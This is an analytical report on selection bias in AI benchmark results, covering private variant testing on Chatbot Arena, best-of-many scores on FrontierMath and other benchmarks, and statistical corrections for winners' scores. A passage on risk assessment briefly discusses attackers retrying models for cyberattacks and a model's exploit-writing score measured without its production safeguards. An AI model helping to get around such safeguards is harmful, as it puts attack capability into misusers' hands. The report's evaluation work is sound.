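Singh, Nan and colleagues investigated private testing on the leaderboard in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Companies could enter unreleased models under code names, see the results, and publish only the variant they preferred. To identify these companies, the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model which company had made it.

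"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private variants from Meta on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and 16 more on its leaderboard for image understanding. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Meta then listed one model publicly, and it ranked second. The counts depend on models correctly naming their makers, and they don't show how many of Meta's 27 variants were candidates for the same release.

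The researchers simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200 and recorded how the top rating rose as the number of variants grew. The full paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. These figures can't both be right, because the best of 20 variants is on average at least as good as the best of 10. By the formula for the expected maximum, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points in the variants' ratings, and the second implies about 27. Neither the abstract nor the text of the researchers' NeurIPS 2025 slides gives a number for this gain.

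In another simulation, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival because it could test many variants while the rival submitted only one.

Singh and colleagues also ran a live test with models from Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard and employed some of the researchers. They entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names.

| | Lower rating | Higher rating | Gap | Models ranked between them |
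|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies (8 billion parameters) | 1,052 (±21/22) | 1,069 (±19/23) | 17 | 4 |
| Two different variants (32 billion parameters) | 1,059 (±18/23) | 1,097 (±29/25) | 38 | 9 |

The intervals overlap in both rows. If they are 95% intervals, each identical copy's rating has a standard error of about 11 points and the difference between two copies has a standard error of about 15, so a gap of 17 points is ordinary noise. Publishing only the better of two such ratings would raise the reported rating by about 6 points on average.

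The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which would usually count as significant despite the overlap, so the larger variants may really differ. But the paper describes these ratings as the "extreme ends" of the scores the two variants obtained. If the researchers chose the widest gap, it is weaker evidence that the variants differ.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. They mainly objected that the simulation of the top rating did not represent the Arena. By their account, it drew ratings from normal distributions with an arbitrary variance instead of fitting the Bradley–Terry model to votes, so the choice of variance determined the result. When they simulated identical submissions using real Arena data, the gain from selection was about 11 points after 50 tests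 and 3,000 votes. They added that new users keep voting after a model's release and that these votes reduce the gain towards zero.

The operators also argued that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between variants. In their view, part of a benchmark's purpose is to help a company find its best model, and any substantial gain must come from a better model. They considered the ratings of the two identical copies consistent because the intervals overlapped. They denied favouring large companies, saying that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that they had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025.

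The operators have a strong case against the simulation's variance, because a standard deviation of 65 points is about ten times the noise in a rating after 3,000 votes. The use of normal distributions is not a serious fault, since ratings based on thousands of votes have roughly normal errors. The full paper contradicts the operators' description of the simulation, as it describes generating battles and fitting the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers may have redone the simulation after the criticism and left the old figure in the summary.

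The operators' estimate of 11 points is plausible. With a standard error of 6.3 points, the formula for 50 equal variants with independent errors gives 14. But the gain depends on the number of votes. At 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires for a rating, the operators' estimate would rise to about 19 points. Even a small gain can matter near the top. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes could change which model ranked first.

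The identical copies' intervals overlap, which supports the claim that the models are equally good. But the overlap doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that publishes the higher of two equal models' ratings benefits from this kind of noise.

As for equal access, LMArena promised in the same reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every company may test multiple variants. This suggests that the existing policy did not make this clear, and some companies may not have known they could.

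### Luck and real differences between variants

How much of a gain is luck depends on how much the variants truly differ. Suppose their true ratings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, and the noise in each rating has standard deviation $\sigma$. The best observed rating among $J$ variants then exceeds the family's average by

$$e_J\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{e_J\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}} + \frac{e_J\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

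where $e_J$ is again the average of the highest of $J$ standard normal draws. The first term on the right is the chosen variant's true advantage over a typical variant, and the second is its luck. The table applies this to 27 variants, with gains in rating points.

| True spread between variants ($\tau$) | Real gain, 3,000 votes | Luck, 3,000 votes | Real gain, 1,000 votes | Luck, 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
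| 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 17 | 7 | 13 | 16 |
| 20 | 38 | 4 | 35 | 11 |

If the variants differ substantially, most of the gain is real and would remain after any number of fresh votes. The operators are therefore right that a large gain from private testing would mostly reflect a better choice of model. Users of the chosen model benefit, but a reader who compares two companies' general ability is comparing the best of 27 attempts with perhaps a single attempt.

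This defence holds only if the company releases the variant that earned the rating. Meta did not clearly do this. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena as saying Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena's operators then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

A real gain on the Arena may also be specific to the Arena. Companies that test models there receive users' prompts and can train on them. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the Arena. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected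 that a language model, not Arena users, had judged the comparisons. So the experiment shows that Arena data helps on similar prompts, but it doesn't measure how much the data would raise a model's rating on the live leaderboard.

Fresh votes remove the luck, but how quickly depends on whether the operators still count the old votes. If they do, a rating that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes will still be about 6.6 points too high after 2,000 fresh ones, and about 1.1 after 27,000. If they count only votes cast after the choice, the bias disappears at once, though the rating is noisier at first. The operators can do this, since according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 they recalculated the ratings of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

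### The proposals and the policy in 2026

Singh and colleagues called for an end to retraction, so that the score of every tested variant would stay on the leaderboard permanently. They also wanted companies to disclose how many variants they had tested, and the operators to set a strict public limit on that number for each company. The table compares these proposals with Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

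| Proposal | Policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives unreleased models' results privately to the company, which may withdraw a model during testing |
| Disclose the number of private variants | No such requirement |
| Set a public cap for each company | Multiple variants allowed, subject to the system's "constraints", with no stated number |

Arena does forbid retraction for public models. Once it starts testing one, nobody can stop the test, and the score will appear. The April version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), has the same rule. A company that wants its model listed through an early release on Arena must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, which addresses the Llama 4 problem for those entries.

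In 2025 Arena's operators proposed to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the model's developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Since September 2025 they have instead marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it has "enough fresh votes". This covers more models, but the policy sets no vote threshold and doesn't require Arena to drop the earlier votes. Readers therefore know that a preliminary score may be inflated, but not how many variants the developer tested.

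Arena also has a commercial interest in keeping companies as customers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. This is a reason to prefer disclosure that outsiders can check, although it doesn't show that revenue has influenced Arena's rules.

A cap could also limit how much a company can change the ranking by entering many models, which it could do even if it reported every score rather than only the best. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that adding ten copies of a well-chosen model to a pool could raise another model by up to 15 places, although one to seven places was more typical.

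### Detecting selection with a second set

Researchers can also hide attempts by testing one system on many datasets and publishing only the favourable results. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) consider a researcher who compares a new algorithm with an old one on $N_A$ datasets and reports only the $N_P$ best results. They assume that the improvements across datasets are normally distributed.

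If the new algorithm is no better on average, each dataset still has a 5% chance of showing a significant improvement at the usual level. With 30 datasets, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. Requiring researchers to report more datasets doesn't help if they can still choose which ones. The best 10 of 30 would show an average improvement of about 1.1 standard deviations, when only 0.52 is needed for significance under a test meant for datasets chosen without regard to their results.

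One could raise the threshold to allow for the selection, but this requires knowing $N_A$, which the researcher hasn't disclosed. It would also make honest researchers prove much larger improvements. Komiyama and Maehara instead propose that an inspector run both algorithms on $N_I$ new datasets, drawn without regard to the results. If $\hat\mu_P$ is the average improvement in the report and $\hat\mu_I$ the average in the inspector's set, both in standard deviations, the inspector calculates

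$$Z = \frac{\hat\mu_P - \hat\mu_I}{\sqrt{1/N_P + 1/N_I}}$$

A value above 1.645 indicates selection at the 5% level. The inspector never needs to know how many datasets the researcher tried.

Komiyama and Maehara tested this on 66 classification datasets. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, did better on average than logistic regression, a simpler method. But a researcher who reported only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression could claim the opposite with a p-value of 0.0026. The inspector, drawing five of the 66 datasets at random each time, detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials.

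The selection was easy to detect here because the researcher had picked the five most extreme results out of 66 and the inspector could draw from the same collection. Milder selection would be harder to detect with so few datasets. An inspector who has to find new datasets may also get a lower average because those datasets are harder or of a different kind, just as accuracy fell on the new ImageNet images. The inspector could then wrongly accuse an honest researcher.

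## Which claims a best-of-many result supports

The same best-of-many result can be strong evidence for one claim and almost no evidence for another. The table lists five claims people commonly base on such results.

| Claim | What it needs | Effect of trying more systems |
|---|---|---|
| Some system solved this problem | A reliable check and a negligible chance of guessing right | None, if both conditions hold |
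| Accuracy $x$ is attainable on this task | A fresh test of the winner, or an adjustment for the number tried | Weakens the claim |
| Current systems cannot do this | Correct scoring and a serious attempt with the systems available | Strengthens the claim |
| A selector could reach $x$ | Evidence that a selector can tell in advance which system to pick | Weakens the claim |
| AI scores $x$ across these tasks | One system that averages $x$ | Weakens the claim |

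### Some system solved this problem

One success shows that a system can solve a problem, provided the success was real. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question isn't enough, because it could be a guess. If ten systems guess at random among four options, at least one of them will be correct on about 94% of the questions.

The more attempts there are, the harder the answer has to be to guess to make a lucky success unlikely. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, at least one of ten random guessers finds it 1% of the time, but at least one of 127 guessers (the number of runs in a study described below) finds it 12% of the time. If each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, at least one of 127 guessers finds the answer about 0.01% of the time.

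Researchers can test whether a successful system guessed a multiple-choice answer by asking the question again with the options in a new order. With four options, a guesser has about a 0.1% chance of being right five more times in a row.

A machine-checked proof removes the problem of guessing, and it remains valid however many attempts failed before it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose these as significant and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

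Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 6 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
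| 548 | 1 | 3 |
| 571 | 1 | 3 |
| The other 63 problems | 0 | 172 |

The solutions to problems 74 and 571 are equally valid, but the results for problem 74 are much stronger evidence of reliability. Its six successes in six attempts give a 95% interval for the success rate of 54% to 100%. Problem 571's one success in three attempts gives an interval of 1% to 91%, which is so wide that it provides almost no information about whether a fourth attempt would succeed.

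The cost of a successful attempt can mislead in the same way. The proof for problem 548 cost $363, but all the attempts on the 68 problems cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Epoch AI kept Astra's official score at 3%, based on the two problems Astra solved under the fixed rules, and reported the other attempts separately. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's best results in mathematics an "existence proof" and says that a fixed list of problems supplies the missing "denominator". Without that list, nobody can tell whether five solved problems came from a list of ten or a thousand.

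Even a checked proof needs someone to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. AI wrote the Lean statements for 18 of the 68 problems, and Epoch AI was still looking for experts to review them when it published the benchmark.

Many benchmarks, including FrontierMath, an older Epoch AI benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, check only the final answer, so their results support a narrower claim. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models found valid solutions to two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone, who noted that both solutions used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved another problem apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. In all three cases a model found the right answer,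 but that isn't good evidence that it could do the reasoning the problem was meant to test.

### Accuracy x is attainable on this task

Attainable accuracy is a claim about future items, so luck matters. Let $p$ be the chance that one system, whose true accuracy is below $x$, nevertheless scores $x$ or more on the test. As in the coin-flip contest, the chance that at least one of $J$ such systems reaches $x$, if their errors are independent, is

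$$1 - (1-p)^J$$

| $p$ for one system | 10 systems | 50 systems | 100 systems | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |

A system with a true accuracy of 70% has about a 3.6% chance of scoring at least 76% on 200 items. A researcher who tests only one system and gets 76% therefore has fairly good evidence that its true accuracy is above 70%. But if the researcher tests 20 systems and all of them have a true accuracy of 70%, there is a 52% chance that at least one will score 76% or more, so a best score of 76% is hardly evidence that any of the 20 is better than 70%.

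The researcher can support the claim by testing the winning system on new items or, if the total number of systems tried is known, by adjusting for that number.

The portfolio can be as small as one model with several settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is the setting that controls how much a model reasons. The corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, one of the benchmarks it reports, has only 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. The best of several similar settings could easily score a problem or two higher than a typical run.

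### Current systems cannot do this

Selection bias works against negative claims. The highest observed score tends to be too high, so if even that score is low, the best system's true score is probably low too.

This argument can be made exact. Let $U(s)$ be the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for a system that scored $s$. For a system chosen in advance, $U(s)$ is at least as high as the true score 95% of the time. As before, $b$ is the truly best system and $\mu^*$ is its true score. Since $\max_j s_j \ge s_b$ and $U$ rises with the score,

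$$U(\max_j s_j) \ge U(s_b)$$

$U(s_b)$ is at least $\mu^*$ with 95% confidence, so $U(\max_j s_j)$ is as well. The researcher can therefore compute the upper limit as if the maximum came from a single system chosen in advance, without adjusting for the number of systems. If the best of 20 systems solves 8 of 100 items, the upper limit is about 14%, and it would be the same with 200 systems. The limit also holds if there were undisclosed attempts, as long as they scored no higher.

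A best-of-many result supports conclusions only about the systems tried, with the tools and effort they were given. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, compares six models on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can find its way through unfamiliar interactive environments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78%, and none of the other five scored above 1.5%. That was strong evidence that none of the six could do well in those conditions. Later in the year, OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI changed two settings in the software around Astra, so the model itself may not account for all of the increase.

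A test's requirements can also make a negative result look broader than it is. In the benchmark above, a model fails an Erdős problem if it doesn't produce a Lean proof within the budget. An OpenAI model's proof about the unit distance problem, another Erdős question, ran to 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but Epoch AI notes that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. A model could find a proof like that and still score zero because it couldn't write the Lean version within the budget.

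Wrong answer keys are a greater threat to negative claims than luck is. If the recorded answer to a problem is wrong, every system that solves the problem correctly loses the point, and trying more systems doesn't correct the error. The inequality above assumes unbiased scores, but a wrong key biases them in favour of the negative claim.

### What a selector or "AI" would score

If $x$ is the per-item oracle's score, "a selector could reach $x$" is justified only as a claim about an upper limit, because the real selectors described earlier scored well below $x$.

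The claim "AI scores $x$ across these tasks" has no support until someone finds a single system that averages $x$. Sometimes one system comes close to that average. In July 2026, the two leading models in OpenAI's table had these scores on the corrected version of FrontierMath.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 83% | 86.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
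| Per-task maximum | 89% | 87.8% | 88.4% |

The composite is only one point above Fable 5's average, so a reader who took 88.4% to describe one model would not be far wrong. On the 13-model matrix at the start of the report, the same mistake would be an error of 3.2 points. Readers need the full score table, not just the top scores, to check the difference. "The best available model on each task averages 88.4%" would be accurate with or without that table.

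### What a determined user could obtain

For some purposes, the maximum is the right quantity to report. Someone assessing the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks wants to know what an attacker could obtain from any available model, not how an average model does on an average attempt, because the attacker can switch models, retry after a failure and use whatever works. The assessor should count lucky successes too, since they still do damage.

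This holds only if the user can recognise success. An attacker can run an exploit and see whether it gives control of the target, so the attacker loses little from a failed attempt unless it alerts the defender. Somebody who follows a model's instructions through months of laboratory work finds out only at the end whether they were right. For that person, the relevant figure is much closer to the score from a single attempt by a model chosen in advance.

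OpenAI reported both kinds of figure for SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without seeing its source code.

| | One attempt | Within four attempts | Four attempts if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |

The last column is calculated from the single-attempt scores. For GPT-5.6 Sol it is far too high, because the model kept failing on the same tasks. Three extra attempts removed 93% of Astra's failures but only 29% of Sol's. An assessor could not have predicted this difference from the single-attempt scores alone, so repeated attempts are worth measuring directly.

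The portfolio must also match what users can get. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses in production. The released version refuses requests to create such attacks. The score is therefore a fair measure of what the model could do if someone stole it or got around the safeguards, but it probably overstates what an ordinary user could obtain.

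For a risk assessment, the upward bias in the best of several scores is often the safer error, because it leads to too much caution rather than too little. Evaluators will underestimate the risk if they try less hard than attackers would. This may well happen, since an attacker who needs only one success can spend months on it.

### FrontierMath: 29%, 46% and 57%

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) used a best-of-many result to estimate what models might soon do reliably. It covered the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. The answers are typically large integers or complicated symbolic numbers, so guessing is very unlikely to succeed, even over many attempts.

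The best score on a single run was 29%. Some earlier evidence suggested that the share of problems a model solves at least once grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of runs. If that growth continued without limit, enough runs would solve every problem. To test this, Epoch AI did 32 runs of GPT-5 and compared them with 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could also search the web.

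| Runs | GPT-5, solved at least once | ChatGPT Agent, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | |

The best-of-many scores of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent both grew more slowly than logarithmically with the number of runs. GPT-5 scored higher with one run, but ChatGPT Agent scored higher with four or more.

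The 29% looks more like the score of a typical GPT-5 run than that of the best one. The gain from a second run implies that GPT-5's score varied by about 1.4 points from run to run. If the first row is an average over the 32 runs, the best of them probably scored about 32%.

Epoch AI also picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each, but GPT-5 solved none of them. With 100 failures, the 95% upper limit on the success rate for a single problem is 3%. Epoch AI acknowledges with an example that the rate may not be zero. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. It would have only about a 12% chance of solving the problem at least once in 132 attempts, although Epoch AI would still count the problem as within reach.

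The researchers then combined every FrontierMath run they had, 127 in all. Between them, these runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%.

| Group of runs | Number of runs | Solved at least once | Problems solved only in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Various models from Epoch AI's regular testing | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
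| Other experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other run had solved. Epoch AI concluded that models from different developers have similar skills, and the 140 problems solved in at least two groups support this. But the regular tests also included a GPT-5 run, so the groups don't fully separate the models. Web search probably helped ChatGPT Agent with its 14 problems, since some FrontierMath problems depend on obscure published results.

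Epoch AI estimated a cap by extending a trend in which each doubling of the runs added about one point less than the doubling before. This gave at most another 7 points for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent together. Epoch AI allowed 6 more for all the other models, which brought the total to 70%. It assumed that up to 10% of the problems contained errors, and inferred that the models of the time probably could not solve the remaining 20%.

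Epoch AI called this guesswork, and the cap depends heavily on how one extends the curve. ChatGPT Agent's gains from successive doublings were 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 points. If the gains keep falling by one point each time, about 6 points remain. If each gain is instead about 83% of the one before, 20 points remain. Both patterns fit the four figures about equally well. Treating the other models the same way would remove the cap.

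### The same problems in 2026

The study also used the 57% to predict roughly where single-model scores were heading, on the grounds that once a model can solve a problem once, a later model is more likely to solve it reliably. Epoch AI separately projected that a model would reach 70% in the first half of 2026.

Single-model scores did climb towards 57%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025. Epoch AI then measured 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and OpenAI reported 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has all 290 problems and the solutions to 237 of them. That access could in principle have helped its models. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on those 237 problems and 42% on the rest, but Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant.

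These totals don't show whether the newer models solved the same problems as the old ones. The best evidence on that comes from Tier 4, a separate set of 48 private research-level problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that by October 2025 the best single run had solved six and all runs together had solved nine. By January 2026 those figures had risen to nine and 13. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 15 in one run, according to Epoch AI.

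| Tier 4 problems before GPT-5.2 Pro's run | Number | Solved by GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 13 | 11 (85%) |
| Never solved | 35 | 4 (11%) |

An earlier success on a problem was thus a very good sign that the next model would solve it. But compared with the previous best run, GPT-5.2 Pro gained four problems that no model had solved before, along with two that earlier models had solved. Epoch AI treats gains on previously unsolved problems as new ability and gains on previously solved ones as better reliability. By that criterion, most of this improvement was new ability, though the numbers are small.

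Epoch AI then corrected the benchmark itself. It had earlier re-reviewed a random sample of problems and found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026 it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version followed on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in those tiers and removed five, so about 43% had been faulty, compared with a 2025 assumption of 10% that was meant to be cautious. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of 50 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

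Scores jumped even for models that had not changed. The corrected scores below come from OpenAI, and the original scores come from its earlier page on GPT-5.5.

| Model, Tiers 1–3 | Original version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.7% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 59.6% |

The corrections cast serious doubt on the claim that 20% of the problems were too hard. Ten of the 300 problems are public, so between 162 and 172 of the 290 private ones were sound. The models of 2025 had solved 165. If the recorded answers to faulty problems were impossible to match, those models had already solved nearly every solvable problem.

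Both models' scores in the table fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 solved 150 of the original problems, which is 87% to 93% of the sound ones, and then scored 85.3% on the corrected set. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 107, or 62% to 66% of the sound ones, and then scored 59.6%. Some faulty problems may still have had answers that a model could find, so the percentages are unlikely to match exactly. Epoch AI could settle the question by regrading the stored answers from 2025 wherever it changed only the answer key.

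The original benchmark probably did cap scores below 70%, but faulty problems seem to have caused most of that cap. GPT-5's curve levelled off at 134 problems, which is 46% of the private set but about 80% of the sound problems. More runs could not have revealed the mistake, because a correct answer fails against a wrong answer key every time.

The projection of 70% by mid-2026 also looks different on the original and corrected problems. On the original problems, even GPT-5.5 Pro fell well short. On the corrected ones, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported 87% for Claude Fable 5 on the day of the release, 12 June. GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, solving 40 of the 41 private problems.

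## Correcting the winning score after selection

A researcher who has reported the highest of many scores can still estimate how much of it was luck, but needs either fresh test items or the scores of the losing systems to do so. Some methods estimate the true score of the winning system, while others estimate the true score of the best system, which may not be the one that won.

### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

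The simplest correction is to split the items at random into two halves. The researcher picks the system with the highest score on the first half, then reports only its score on the second half. If $W$ is the system picked and $s'_W$ is its score on the second half, then

$$E[s'_W] = E[\mu_W] = \mu^* - \text{regret}$$

The reported score is therefore correct on average for the system picked, regardless of how many candidates there were or how similar their errors were. It tends to fall below the true score of the best system, as with the split attempts described earlier. Viakhirev and colleagues note that the average shortfall equals the regret.

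Suppose two systems have true scores of 80% and 78% and err independently on 500 items. The higher of their measured scores averages 80.3%. If the researcher instead picks the higher scorer on 250 items and reports its score on the other 250, that score averages 79.4%, because the researcher picks the worse system 29% of the time. Choosing on all 500 items would lower that rate to 22%.

So splitting leads to worse choices. It also makes the reported score noisier, raising the standard error in this example from 1.8 points to about 2.5. The loss from choosing worse can be large. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, simulated a job-training trial that compared 13 sites. Choosing a site with half of the data reduced the average benefit of the chosen site by more than 25%.

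Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the halves, repeating the procedure and averaging the two results. If a different system wins on each half, the average describes the selection procedure rather than either system.

If the candidates are learners, the researcher must also keep the scoring items out of training. Nested cross-validation does this with two loops. The researcher sets aside a fifth of the data, compares all the variants by ordinary cross-validation on the rest, trains the winner on those four fifths, and scores it on the fifth set aside. The researcher repeats this for each fifth and averages the five scores. On the shuffled colon labels described earlier, where the best of 124 variants seemed to have an error of 31%, this procedure should have given an average error of about 35.5% or more.

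According to Viakhirev and colleagues, Varma and Simon showed in 2006 that nested cross-validation removes the optimism from a tuned model's score, and Cawley and Talbot found in 2010 that this optimism can be comparable in size to the differences between learning algorithms. The nested score usually slightly underestimates the best variant's true score, partly because of regret and partly because each winner trained on only four fifths of the data. Setting aside more data for scoring makes the score less noisy but leaves less for choosing and training. Van Hasselt likewise warns that reducing the variance of cross-validation significantly risks a large bias.

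### Shrinking the scores together

Shrinkage needs no new items. It moves every score towards a common value $w$, usually the average, by an amount that depends on how noisy the scores are. The James–Stein estimate of system $j$'s true score is

$$\hat\mu_j = w + \left(1 - \frac{(J-2)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_k (s_k - w)^2}\right)_{\!+}(s_j - w)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error of one score and the plus sign means that a negative bracket counts as zero. The fraction compares the spread that noise alone would produce with the spread of the observed scores. If the two are about equal, the bracket is near zero and every system gets roughly the average. Suppose instead that there are many systems, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.8 points and the observed scores have one of 3 points. The bracket is then about 0.64, so a leader 5 points above the average moves to 3.2 points above it.

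The formula assumes at least three systems with independent, normal errors of equal variance. It reduces total squared error across all systems, but it may not improve the estimate for the winner.

Møllersen and Holsbø propose a variant for the best score, called "JS max". They choose $w$ by trial and error so that, if the shrunk scores were the true ones, simulated contests would produce the observed winning score on average. The highest shrunk score is their estimate of the best true score. They tested it on their simulated contests of 1,000 classifiers and 3,000 items, in which the best true accuracy is about 90%.

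| Simulated classifiers | Highest observed score | Highest after shrinking to the average | JS max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent | 91.73% | 90.00% | 91.25% |
| Unequal, independent | 91.29% | 88.75% | 90.84% |
| Equal, correlated | 91.40% | 89.99% | 90.77% |
| Unequal, correlated | 91.01% | 88.74% | 90.48% |

JS max removed between about a quarter and a half of the excess, so its estimate was still too high every time. Shrinking to the average worked almost perfectly for equal classifiers but gave an estimate about 1.25 points too low for unequal ones.

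That second failure probably comes from the calculation, not from the James–Stein method. With 3,000 items, noise accounts for about two fifths of the variance among the unequal, independent classifiers' scores. The formula should therefore keep about 61% of the winner's lead over the average and give a corrected score of about 90.3%. The published 88.75% is the average true accuracy. The researchers appear to have used the whole spread of the observed scores as their measure of noise, which would attribute every difference to luck.

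Møllersen and Holsbø also applied JS max to three Kaggle contests. In the obesity-risk contest, the winning score was 91.16%. When they simulated a contest in which each team's true accuracy equalled its observed score, the winning score averaged 91.59%, with a 95% interval of 91.28% to 91.91%. The real winning score lies below this interval, so the observed scores are probably more spread out than the true accuracies. JS max estimated the best true accuracy at 90.50%, and about a quarter of the teams had scored higher than that. This estimate is too low if the teams' errors were more alike than the researchers assumed.

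In the cassava contest, where the winner had a clear lead, JS max reduced the winning score from 91.32% to 89.43%, below the runner-up's observed score. Møllersen and Holsbø consider the method unsuitable here, because shrinkage lowers an exceptional system's score as if an ordinary system had achieved it by luck.

The melanoma estimate is also doubtful. JS max reduced the winning AUC from 0.949 to 0.899, but almost two thirds of the teams had scored above 0.899. If no team's true AUC were above 0.899 and the teams' errors were independent and roughly symmetric, no more than about half should have scored above it. The JS max calculation assumed independence, which Møllersen and Holsbø acknowledge exaggerates the bias.

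Other versions of shrinkage assume a different distribution of true scores, and they can fail badly if the assumption is wrong. Andrews and colleagues simulated selecting neighbourhoods with good prospects for children in 50 US urban areas. Intervals from a common shrinkage method that assumes a normal distribution contained the true value as little as 1% of the time in some areas and over 80% in others.

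### Conditioning on having won

Andrews and colleagues take a different approach, asking what true score would make the winner's result typical of a system that had won. Suppose the errors are independent and normal, and the runner-up scored $s_{(2)}$. The winner's score must have been above $s_{(2)}$, so it follows a normal distribution with everything below $s_{(2)}$ cut off. The estimate is the value of $\mu$ that puts the observed score $s_W$ at the median of this distribution:

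$$\frac{1-\Phi\big((s_W-\mu)/\sigma\big)}{1-\Phi\big((s_{(2)}-\mu)/\sigma\big)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Whichever system wins, the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The size of the correction depends on the winner's lead. The table applies the formula to a winner that scored 80% on 500 items.

| Lead over the runner-up | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 80.0% |
| 2 points | 79.6% |
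| 1 point | 78.4% |
| 0.2 points (one item) | 69.1% |

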